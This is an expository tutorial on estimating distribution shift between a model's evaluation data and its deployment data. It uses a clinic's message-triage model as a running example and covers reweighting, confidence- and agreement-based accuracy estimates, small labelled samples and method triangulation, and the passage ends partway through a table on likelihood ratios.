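# Method triangulation for estimating distribution shift between evaluation and deployment

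## What drift is, and what triangulation adds

Distribution shift, or drift, is any difference between the cases used to evaluate a model and the cases it receives in deployment. Drift can make even a carefully computed evaluation score a poor guide to performance in deployment. Method triangulation is a way to estimate how far off the score may be. An analyst estimates the same quantity by several methods, each with its own sources of error, and learns from how closely the estimates agree. Social scientists and epidemiologists have long used the idea informally, and statisticians have recently formalized it mathematically.

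A clinic wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and not urgent. On 1,600 evaluation messages that clinicians have already labeled, the model sorts 82% correctly. The clinic then starts using the model. What can the staff infer from the 82% about next month's messages?

Drift is a difference between two probability distributions. The target distribution, P, is the one a conclusion should hold for, in this case the messages that patients will send to a clinic. The sampling distribution, P′, is the one the evaluation messages came from. Both are distributions over pairs of an input X (the message) and an outcome Y (the right answer). P′ and P are seldom identical. For example, the clinic may have taken its evaluation messages from last year's archive or from one of its four sites, or dropped those on which the clinicians disagreed.

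### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, P′(x) ≠ P(x), while the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same, P′(y | x) = P(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. At the clinic, suppose that 80% of the evaluation messages were long, and that the model sorted 87% of the long messages and 62% of the short ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 82%. If half the messages in deployment are short, accuracy falls to 74.5%, even though the correct answer for any given message hasn't changed.

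A conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, is a change in the outcome given the input. For example, the clinic might adopt a new rule on which fevers count as urgent. The messages look the same, but the right answer flips for 5% of them. If the model used to get 80% of those right, its overall accuracy drops from 82% to 79%, and nobody could detect the drop from the messages alone.

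Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same: P′(y) ≠ P(y), but P′(x | y) = P(x | y). Suppose 10% of the evaluation messages were urgent, and the model was right on 55% of these and 85% of the rest, which again gives an overall accuracy of 82%. In a bad winter, 30% of messages are urgent, and accuracy falls to 76%.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the three formal definitions and calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle. When urgent cases become more common, the mix of messages changes, and so does the chance that an ambiguous message is urgent. An analyst who sees only that the messages have changed cannot tell which definition applies, and the right correction depends on which one does.

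### The two parts of the error

Write θ for the quantity of interest, here accuracy, so that θ(P) is accuracy in deployment and θ(P′) is the accuracy the model would show on an unlimited supply of evaluation messages. The score the clinic actually has is θ(P′ₙ), computed on n messages. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, split its error in two:

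θ(P′ₙ) − θ(P) = [θ(P′ₙ) − θ(P′)] + [θ(P′) − θ(P)]

The first bracket is sampling uncertainty, the error from having finitely many cases. The second is distributional uncertainty, the error from sampling from the wrong distribution. A conclusion has internal validity if it is correct about θ(P′) and external validity if it is correct about θ(P).

The usual 95% confidence interval deals with the first bracket only. For 82% on 1,600 independent items the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,600), or 0.96 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 82 ± 1.9 points, an interval from 80.1% to 83.9%. Nothing in the calculation refers to P. Suppose, as in the bad winter, that θ(P′) is 82% and θ(P) is 76%, and let the clinic collect more messages from the same archive:

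| Evaluation items | 95% interval | Error from the shift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | ± 1.9 points | 6 points | 6.08 points |
| 16,000 | ± 0.6 points | 6 points | 6.01 points |
| 160,000 | ± 0.2 points | 6 points | 6.00 points |

The last column is the root mean square of both parts together. Doing a hundred times the labelling work reduces the error by less than a tenth of a point. The interval also narrows around the wrong value, so its coverage of θ(P), or how often it would contain the true figure, is close to zero in every row.

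Stating more carefully what the interval covers does not close this gap. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The ordinary interval is valid for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. But generalized accuracy in this sense is θ(P′), which leaves open whether users will ask questions similar to those in the benchmark.

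The second bracket matters more the larger it is relative to the first, and *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022) distinguishes three regimes. At the clinic, a shift that moved accuracy by 0.1 points would be negligible next to a standard error of 0.96, and the ordinary interval would be adequate. If the shift were worth about one point, both brackets would matter. If it were worth six, the ordinary interval would be nearly irrelevant. The paper's method focuses on the middle case and treats the shift as random. Turning disagreement between estimates into an interval depends heavily on that assumption.

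Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are a rare case where the second bracket can be observed directly, because official records later supplied a value close to θ(P). In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In May 2021, Delphi-Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Household Pulse, with about 75,000 per wave, overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points then, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

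Their analysis uses an exact identity. When n people respond from a population of N, the error of the sample mean is the product of the correlation between responding and the answer given, √((N − n)/n), and the standard deviation of the answers. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to produce the 17 points. By April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, against 14% for one with 2,700.

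With language models, the gap between test and use can be wider still. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three models, all of them now old. Working alone from the full text, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models on the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%. Only part of this 60-point gap is distribution shift. The inputs did drift, since the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the quantity measured also changed, from the model's answer to the person's final answer.

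### From surveying to method triangulation

If more data of the same kind cannot reveal the second bracket, we need another kind of evidence. Combining different kinds of evidence is called triangulation, a term borrowed from surveying. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) dates the surveying technique to at least the 1600s. To find the distance to a tower across a river, a surveyor measures a baseline on the near bank, sights the tower from each end, and computes the distance from the baseline and the two angles. Two sightlines will nearly always cross somewhere, even if one is wrong, so the surveyor needs a third to detect a mistake. If the three lines don't meet in a point, some measurement is off, and the size of the small triangle between them gives an idea of how far. But if the map places all three stations 50 metres too far east, the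 lines will still meet in a point, and the tower's estimated position will also be 50 metres too far east.

The sociologist Norman Denzin, whose 1970 work Jeong and Rothenhäusler cite, helped establish triangulation in the social sciences. He distinguished four kinds, which use several data sources, investigators, theories or methods. Epidemiologists adopted triangulation because they cannot run randomised trials for many causes of disease, and every substitute has a characteristic flaw. Lawlor and colleagues define it as integrating results from approaches whose key sources of potential bias are different and largely unrelated. They ask researchers to state in advance which way each bias would push the result, and ideally to include approaches whose biases push in opposite directions.

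Triangulation differs from replication, in which other people repeat a study to see whether the result holds. Replication guards well against chance and carelessness but is weak against a flaw in the design, since a repeat of the study will have the same flaw. Jeong and Rothenhäusler attribute this point to a 2018 article by the epidemiologists Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith. The clinic, for example, could draw two more sets of 1,600 messages from its archive and get 81% and 83%. The three scores would agree about as well as chance allows, but all would be estimates of θ(P′). In the American vaccine data, the two big surveys came within three points of each other in May 2021, while both were at least 14 points too high.

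To triangulate, the clinic would instead estimate θ(P) with methods that can fail in different ways. It could reweight the evaluation score to the mix of long and short messages it now receives, which gives the 74.5% computed earlier but would be wrong if the rule for urgency has changed. It could also have clinicians label 200 recent messages, and find that the model got 146 right, or 73%. That estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points but needs no assumption about which kind of shift occurred, provided the 200 are a random sample of current messages. The two estimates differ by only 1.5 points. The original 82% is nine points above the second estimate, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap.

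If two estimates of the same quantity differ by nine points, at least one of them is wrong by 4.5 points or more, setting sampling error aside. Agreement between estimates does not show that either is accurate without an assumption about how their errors arise. The 2025 commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source that misclassifies the outcome and so biases several methods in the same direction. Similarly, if the clinic's labelling guide is out of date, every estimate that relies on it will be wrong.

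Researchers disagree about how different the methods must be. In epidemiology, Lawlor and colleagues say that running several statistical analyses on one dataset is not triangulation, because the same measurement error and unmeasured causes affect them all. In statistics, Jeong and Rothenhäusler compare several estimators on a single dataset, and Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann call this method triangulation. The epidemiologists' objection holds for any error that moves all the estimators equally. But the comparison can still detect a shift that moves them by different amounts, as the statisticians' random model implies it will. The value of the single-dataset approach therefore depends on whether a given shift does this, which is an empirical question.

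### The size of a shift and its cost

Methods can triangulate the size of the shift, meaning how far apart P′ and P are, or the resulting change in performance, θ(P′) − θ(P). Estimating the size of the shift does not by itself give an estimate of the change in performance.

A common measure of the size of drift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The model is right" is an event, so accuracy cannot fall by more than this distance, but it can fall by less or not at all. If 60% of the clinic's messages moved from one topic to another that the model handles equally well, the distance would be 0.6 and accuracy would not change. A small distance can also hide a large increase in a serious error. If 2% of messages now describe a reaction to a new drug, and the model marks all of these emergencies as not urgent,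 accuracy falls by less than two points, but missed emergencies rise from 4.5% to 6.4% of all messages, an increase of more than 40%. The distance computed from inputs alone can mislead even more, since it is exactly zero after the new rule on fevers although accuracy drops by three points.

A large shift in the data can leave a model's average performance almost unchanged. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital system. A detector that compared images and model outputs detected the change, with some delay. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, hardly changed. But that figure is an average over 14 findings, and in the paper's experiments with artificial shifts, the scores for individual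 findings changed more than the averages did.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) designed tests that separate the size of a shift from the harm it does. They altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same. A monitor that compared representations raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared outputs raised none. In two other models, they changed the outputs directly, at three strengths each. The representation monitor missed all six changes, although the four stronger ones made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

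The cause of a shift matters as well. A sudden rise in patients' recorded ages may mean that the clinic has older patients, or that a software fault has corrupted the age field. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that either source can produce the same observed change, and that an analyst has to know which one caused the change in order to test its effect on the model.

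### The steps of the task

1. State the quantity θ and the target distribution P that the conclusion concerns.
2. Measure the drift from inputs, from model outputs and from a few labelled deployment cases.
3. Choose methods for estimating θ(P) that do not share the same errors.
4. Compare their disagreement with what sampling alone would produce, and widen the interval accordingly.
5. Check the result against known facts about the deployment population, and test whether the shift looks random or has a definite direction.
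6. Where the assumptions fail, fall back on weaker bounds that need only some of the methods to be right.

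## Measuring drift from inputs, model outputs and a few labels

After its first month of using the model, the clinic has 1,600 labelled evaluation messages, about 10,000 unlabelled messages from patients, and a few hours of clinicians' time for labelling more. Unlabelled messages cost almost nothing and labels are expensive, so evaluators usually compare inputs first, then model outputs, and collect more labels last. The input and output comparisons detect many shifts, but both can miss a conditional shift.

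### Comparing inputs

The simplest comparison takes one feature at a time. The standardized mean difference is the feature's mean in deployment minus its mean in evaluation, divided by a pooled standard deviation:

d = (m_P − m_P′) / √((s²_P + s²_P′) / 2)

Dividing the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation puts word counts, ages and yes-or-no features on one scale. At the clinic, the share of long messages fell from 80% to 50%, so d = −0.3 / √((0.25 + 0.16) / 2), or −0.66. Epidemiologists often treat anything beyond 0.1 in either direction as an imbalance worth attention.

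Comparing means does not detect changes in spread or in how features combine. Suppose that in both samples half the messages come from new patients and half concern medicines. In the evaluation data, the two features are independent. In deployment, every new patient writes about medicines and nobody else does. Both standardized differences are zero, yet half the evaluation messages are of kinds that no longer occur.

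A classifier can pick up such combinations. The evaluator pools evaluation and deployment inputs, trains a classifier to predict which set each came from, and tests it on held-out inputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes this "classifier two-sample test" as widely used for high-dimensional data, and cites a monitor for diabetic eye screening that used it to detect changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses and demographics.

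The classifier's accuracy also puts a floor under the size of the shift. Let A₁ be the share of deployment cases that it labels correctly, A₀ the share of evaluation cases, and A their average, the balanced accuracy. Now take the event "the classifier labels this case as deployment". Its probability is A₁ under P and 1 − A₀ under P′. Since total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, it is at least as large as the difference for this one:

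TV(P, P′) ≥ A₁ − (1 − A₀) = A₁ + A₀ − 1 = 2A − 1

A balanced accuracy of 80% therefore implies a total variation distance of at least 0.6. Equivalently, at least 60% of the probability in one distribution would have to move to make it match the other (Michel and Näf, 2020, *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*).

A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance between two distributions. In the example with new patients and medicines, the true distance between the inputs is 0.5. A classifier that labels a message "deployment" whenever the two features match is right about every deployment message and half the evaluation messages, so its balanced accuracy is 75% and the bound is exactly 0.5. A logistic regression on the same two features, with no interaction term, would give every message a probability of one half, so its accuracy would be 50% and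 its bound zero. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the general rule that the bound falls short of the true distance by twice the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier. Here the excess is 25 percentage points and the shortfall is 0.5. Low accuracy from a weak classifier therefore doesn't show that two distributions are close, since it may reflect the classifier rather than the data.

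The accuracies are estimates, so Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error. With 500 held-out cases from each source and 80% accuracy on both, the standard error of A₁ + A₀ is √(2 × 0.16 / 500), or 0.025. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a distance of at least 0.56 with about 95% confidence.

They also show how the usual cutoff can hide a rare change. In their simulation, the second distribution was the same as the first except for 1% of cases drawn from elsewhere. A random forest that called a case "second" when its probability exceeded 0.5 did no better than chance on 10,000 cases from each source (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 cases from the second distribution and 13 from the first, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0009). This matters to the clinic because a new drug reaction would begin as a small cluster of unusual messages.

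Conversely, a very strong classifier can detect differences that don't affect the model's performance. Two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data some difference will show up, however trivial. If the clinic's messaging app adds a new footer, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy using the footer alone, even if the model handles the messages as well as before.

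Putting an upper limit on the harm also requires knowing how sharply the model's loss can change as its input changes. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensitivity in a diagnostic for replacing one model with another trained on shifted data. It bounds the change in average loss on the original distribution by the sum of four terms: the gap between sample and population loss for the old model, the same gap for the new one, the difference between the two models' losses on their own training samples, and a penalty for the shift. The penalty is at most the model's sensitivity times the distance the inputs have moved. If the terms were 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, the loss could change by at most 0.20, and might not change at all.

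TRACE assumes covariate shift. Nobody can compute a large network's worst-case sensitivity, so the practical version of TRACE replaces it with a high percentile of the sensitivities measured on real cases. The guarantee then holds only if that percentile is high enough. The clinic could use TRACE to check that a retrained model still handles the archive's messages, but not to learn the current model's accuracy in deployment.

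Evaluators can run similar comparisons on a model's outputs and internal representations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares a classifier's most recent scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It uses maximum mean discrepancy for the internal representations, which compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples.

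How well an alarm detects a shift depends heavily on which output it watches. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested alarms on streams of decisions by language models, with thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms in simulation. Alarms based on the system's risk score caught 97% to 99% of changes of domain but none of the changes in class frequency, which is the kind of shift the clinic had in its bad winter. A separate drift alarm and a label test together covered all four kinds of shift in the experiment.

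### Reweighting the evaluation cases

If some kinds of message have become more common, the clinic can make the corresponding evaluation messages count for more. The weight is a density ratio, w(x) = p(x) / p′(x), and the estimate of accuracy is the weighted average

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{the model is right on case i}

Long messages went from 80% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Short ones went from 20% to 50%, so each gets 2.5. The weighted average of the accuracies, 87% on long messages and 62% on short ones, is the 74.5% found earlier.

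With many features, there are too many cells to count the cases in each, but the classifier from the previous comparison can estimate the ratio. If it was trained on equal numbers of messages from both sources and gives a message a probability c of coming from deployment, the message's estimated weight is c / (1 − c). For example, a message with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as n divided by the average squared weight. For the clinic's long and short messages, this is 1,600 / 1.56, or 1,024. If short messages had been only 1% of the evaluation set, their weight would be 50 and the effective sample size about 63, because half the estimate would depend on 16 messages. For kinds of message that never appeared in the evaluation set, the ratio is infinite and the method fails.

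Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, explain that reweighting requires the distribution of outcomes given the input to be the same in evaluation and deployment, and the ratio of deployment to evaluation input densities to stay bounded. If only some evaluation cases were labelled, as in many evaluation sets, the evaluator must also divide each weight by the probability that a case with those features was labelled. This correction works only if, among cases with the same features, being labelled is unrelated to the outcome.

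The clinic would probably violate that condition if it had dropped the messages on which its clinicians disagreed. Messages that divide clinicians are likely to be hard for the model too, even compared with others of the same length and topic. Ulichney and Coston point out that we cannot use the data available before deployment to test directly whether this condition holds or whether the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same.

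Their own estimator adds a second model, which predicts the loss from a case's features. It averages those predictions over the deployment cases and corrects them using the weighted evaluation cases. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the two parts, so errors of 10% in each leave a bias on the order of 1%. They tested it on intensive-care records by applying a model from one hospital to three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, so that the true error was known, their estimator had the least bias at the three shifted hospitals. In separate simulations, they changed the outcome given the features, and every estimator they tried became more biased as the change grew. Adjusting for measured features can also leave much of a real gap in place, since the records may lack the features that matter.

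### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. An evaluator can estimate accuracy by running the model on unlabelled deployment cases and averaging the probabilities of its chosen answers. If the clinic's model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 to its answers for four messages, the estimated accuracy is their average, 80%.

The estimate is right if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, which makes the raw average too optimistic, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain. Evaluators therefore correct it with the labelled evaluation set. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, give the formulas for two common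 corrections:

- **Difference of confidences** subtracts the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy. Suppose average confidence was 90% on the evaluation messages, where accuracy was 82%, and is 86% in deployment. The estimate is 82 − (90 − 86), or 78%.
- **Average thresholded confidence** first finds the threshold that the right share of evaluation cases exceeds. If 82% of the evaluation messages have a confidence above 0.74, and 77% of the deployment messages do, the estimate is 77%.

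A single correction for all answers can still be inaccurate when some classes are rare. Networks trained on unbalanced data are typically overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so a correction that gets the overall figure right can be wrong for both. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues built MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately and combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error compared with earlier methods, by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in image segmentation. MOVAL still needs labelled data from P′ for calibration.

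How well confidence predicts accuracy depends on the model. Deng and colleagues measured how much of the variation in true accuracy each score explained across 95 sets of artificially corrupted images. Thresholded confidence explained 98% for the DenseNet network and 41% for ConvNeXt. In a separate test, they used the scores to rank 45 tumour classifiers on tissue slides from outside the models' original distribution. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.11 for thresholded confidence and 0.05 for difference of confidences, little better than a random ordering.

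Scores that also measure how widely the model spreads its answers over the classes did better. The best of these, the nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities, explained 97% of the variation for ConvNeXt and reached a rank correlation of 0.77 on the slides. To convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy, an evaluator needs a line fitted on labelled, shifted test sets, and the new shift must follow the same line. The score also became less reliable when classes were severely unbalanced.

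*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. The error of average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted labels than the error of an alternative based on optimal transport, which matches predictions to a reference mix of classes with the least total mismatch. Most of the alternative's errors stayed below 0.1. Its reference mix comes from the training data, so the method relies on that mix still being roughly right.

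### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A second model can supply some of the missing information. In the simplest version, the evaluator runs both models on the same unlabelled cases and uses their agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy. If the models make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as agreement and inflate the estimate.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a broadly trained outside model as the reference, in a method called FRAP:

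1. Run the model under test and the reference model on each unlabelled case.
2. Rescale the reference model's probabilities so that, over all the cases, they are as close as possible to those of the model under test.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each case, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Score the case by multiplying the tested model's probability for each answer by the averaged probability for that answer, and adding up the products.
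5. On labelled evaluation data, find the threshold below which the share of cases equals the known error rate. The share of deployment cases below it is the estimated error.

Suppose the clinic's model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 for a message, and the reference gives it 0.7. With weights of 0.56 for the model and 0.44 for the reference, the averaged probability is 0.81 and the score is 0.75. If the reference instead gives "urgent" 0.3, the average falls to 0.64 and the score to 0.61. With a threshold of 0.65, the clinic would count the second case as an error.

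In tests on 18 groups of shifted image data, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for thresholded confidence, 12.3 for plain average confidence and 14.9 for disagreement between copies of a model. The errors varied widely across the groups. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, a standard image set, FRAP was off by 2.1 points and average confidence by 11.5. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and average confidence by 2.0.

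In a stress test, Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reference model with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.1 points, still lower than that of thresholded confidence. They interpret this as robustness. It also means that much of the method's accuracy must come from the tested model's own confidence and the threshold, since a random reference contains no information about the images. FRAP is therefore less independent of the confidence methods than its design suggests. Its average error of 6.5 points is also about as large as the six-point drop the clinic wants to detect.

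### Why unlabelled inputs cannot settle accuracy

Better estimators may reduce these errors, but no estimator can remove the need for an assumption about how the outcome depends on the input. Accuracy in deployment is the average of r(x) over the deployment inputs, where r(x) is the probability that the model's answer to input x is right. An evaluator can learn from unlabelled data how common each x is, what the model answers, how confident it is, and what any number of other models answer. None of this restricts r(x), because r(x) also depends on the true outcomes.

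Accuracy is 90% if r(x) is 0.9 for every message, and 20% if r(x) is 0.2 for every message. Both cases can produce exactly the same unlabelled data, so a label-free method must return the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 35 percentage points in at least one of them.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the features completely determine the label in the source data. In deployment the features have the same distribution, but random corruption changes some labels. A previously perfect model is now wrong on every corrupted case, with no change in its inputs, answers or confidence. The clinic's new rule on fevers has the same effect, except that it changes the labels for a specific kind of message instead of at random.

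Label-free methods get around this by assuming that some relationship stays the same from evaluation to deployment. Reweighting assumes this for the outcome given the input, confidence methods for the relationship between confidence and accuracy, and agreement methods for the relationship between agreement and accuracy. Even under covariate shift, where r(x) stays fixed, the evaluation set doesn't determine accuracy on kinds of input it never contained.

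When such a relationship roughly holds, a label-free estimate can be more accurate than reusing the old score. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) compared the two on artificial shifts in networks of linked data. As the shift grew, true accuracy fell. The label-free estimate tracked the fall closely, though not exactly, while the old score was fixed by construction.

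### Labelling a small deployment sample

A random sample of correctly labelled deployment cases avoids the assumptions of the label-free methods, at the price of sampling uncertainty. For a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n):

| Labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| 200 | ± 5.5 points |
| 683 | ± 3.0 points |
| 1,537 | ± 2.0 points |

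Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. From its 200 recent labels, the clinic can estimate only that accuracy is between about 67% and 79%, which is too wide a range to tell a mild decline from a serious one. The margin is much wider for rare groups. If 10% of messages are urgent, 100 labels include about ten urgent ones, and an accuracy of 55% on those has a margin of roughly 31 points.

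Prediction-powered inference uses predictions on unlabelled cases, which can narrow the margin of error even if the predictions are imperfect. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the technique to a wide class of estimators. At the clinic, a second language model could read every message with the first model's answer and predict the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the first model is right on 80% of 100 labelled messages, while the average prediction is 84% for those messages and 81% for all messages, labelled and unlabelled. The labelled sample was apparently three points easier than usual, so the clinic corrects its estimate to 80 + (81 − 84), or 77%.

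If the second model is too generous by some fixed amount, the error enters both averages and cancels. Zou and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor, set to 1 in this example, and choose it from the data to minimise the variance. With n labelled cases, N unlabelled ones and a correlation ρ between the predictions and the truth, the variance for an estimate of accuracy becomes

(variance from labels alone) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

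With 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled messages, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the margin from 7.8 to 6.3 points, the same margin as about 155 labels alone would give. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 3.5 points, equivalent to about 505 labels. In large samples, a useless predictor leaves the margin unchanged.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on stronger assumptions to estimate accuracy from very few labels. The method runs several classifiers on every case and models the distribution of their scores separately for each true class. The labelled cases help to identify which group of scores belongs to which class, and the fitted model then gives each unlabelled case a probability of belonging to each class. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, it estimated accuracy to within 1.5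 points on average over five binary tasks, compared with 3.4 points for the next best method. Its advantage over using labels alone shrank as the number of labels grew, from an error 5.6 times smaller with 20 labels to 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100.

Both techniques, in their basic form, require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. The clinic can meet this condition by choosing at random which of this month's messages to label. If it combined its archive labels with this month's unlabelled messages, the drift would again bias the estimate. Zou and colleagues have versions for that situation that assume covariate shift.

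### Reproducing known changes in labelled data

Engineers sometimes know part of what changed, such as a table that failed to load or an update that altered a unit of measurement. They can then make the same change to old labelled data and measure its effect. Counterfactual model testing, a method from Leest and colleagues, takes this approach. For example, if patients' ages are now missing from 60% of records, the evaluator removes 60% of the ages from the labelled data and fills the gaps with the default value the live system uses. The evaluator then reweights the labelled cases to match the current population, using only features the fault did not affect. Finally, the evaluator runs the model on the altered cases and scores its answers against the known labels.

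Faults need to be separated from population changes because reweighting can make an estimate worse when it treats one as the other. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. When less active users became more common, reweighting estimated F1 with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a fault recorded zero activity for a random half of users, reweighting had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Reweighting had given extra weight to subscribers who really were inactive, and who leave more often, to represent active users whose data was missing.

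The main experiments used twelve public datasets with known population differences and three datasets that run over time. The researchers added six kinds of fault, covering missing, stale and inconsistent data, and tested three families of model. For faults that made data missing, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce the fault and reweight |
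|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Music subscribers | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

For F1 on the loan data under the same faults, the combined method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 3.39 points against 2.90. The main experiments tested the method under favourable conditions, since the researchers introduced the faults themselves and specified which ones had occurred. When they combined four faults and specified only some of them, the error grew with the number left out.

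In a twelve-week simulation with the subscriber data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and it came as the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish the cause. True labels in this setting arrive after 37 days, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the fall more than a month late.

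Each measurement therefore has shifts that it misses, even when they lower accuracy:

| Measurement | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized mean differences | The chosen features are the ones that matter | Changes in spread or in combinations of features; conditional shift |
| Classifier for evaluation or deployment | The classifier is strong enough to find the difference | Rare or subtle changes in inputs; conditional shift |
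| Density-ratio weighting | The outcome given the input is unchanged, and the evaluation set covers the deployment inputs | Conditional shift; new kinds of input |
| Model confidence | The link between confidence and accuracy carries over | New errors made with high confidence; conditional shift |
| Agreement between models | The link between agreement and accuracy carries over | Errors that the models share; conditional shift |
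| Small labelled deployment sample | The sample is random and the labels are correct | Changes smaller than the margin, confined to rare groups, or later than the sample |
| Reproducing known changes | Engineers have identified the important changes | Unidentified faults; conditional shift |

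## Choosing methods that do not share the same errors

Six of the seven measurements in the last table can miss a conditional shift. If the clinic used all six and none showed a problem, it would still not know whether the new rule on fevers had lowered accuracy. Labels on enough recent messages could reveal the drop without any of the six. The value of agreement between methods therefore depends much more on how they can fail than on how many there are.

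### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between methods supports a conclusion to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if it were false. Suppose a method returns "no serious drift" with probability 0.8 when that is true and 0.2 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so this result multiplies the odds of no serious drift by four. If two such methods err independently, their probabilities multiply, and the ratio when both return this result is 0.64 / 0.04 = 16. Starting from even odds, one such result raises the probability of no serious drift to 80%, and two raise it to 94%.

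Now suppose that half the time a common cause, such as a fault in the archive that both methods use, makes the two reports identical. The rest of the time the reports are independent.

P(both report it | true) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72

P(both report it | false) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

The ratio falls from 16 to 6, and the probability from 94% to 86%. The second report now multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

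A common cause can also push every report in the same direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the methods have the same blind spot and report "no serious drift" whatever the truth, and that otherwise they err independently:

| Methods, all reporting "no serious drift" | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
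| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000,000 | 2.0 |

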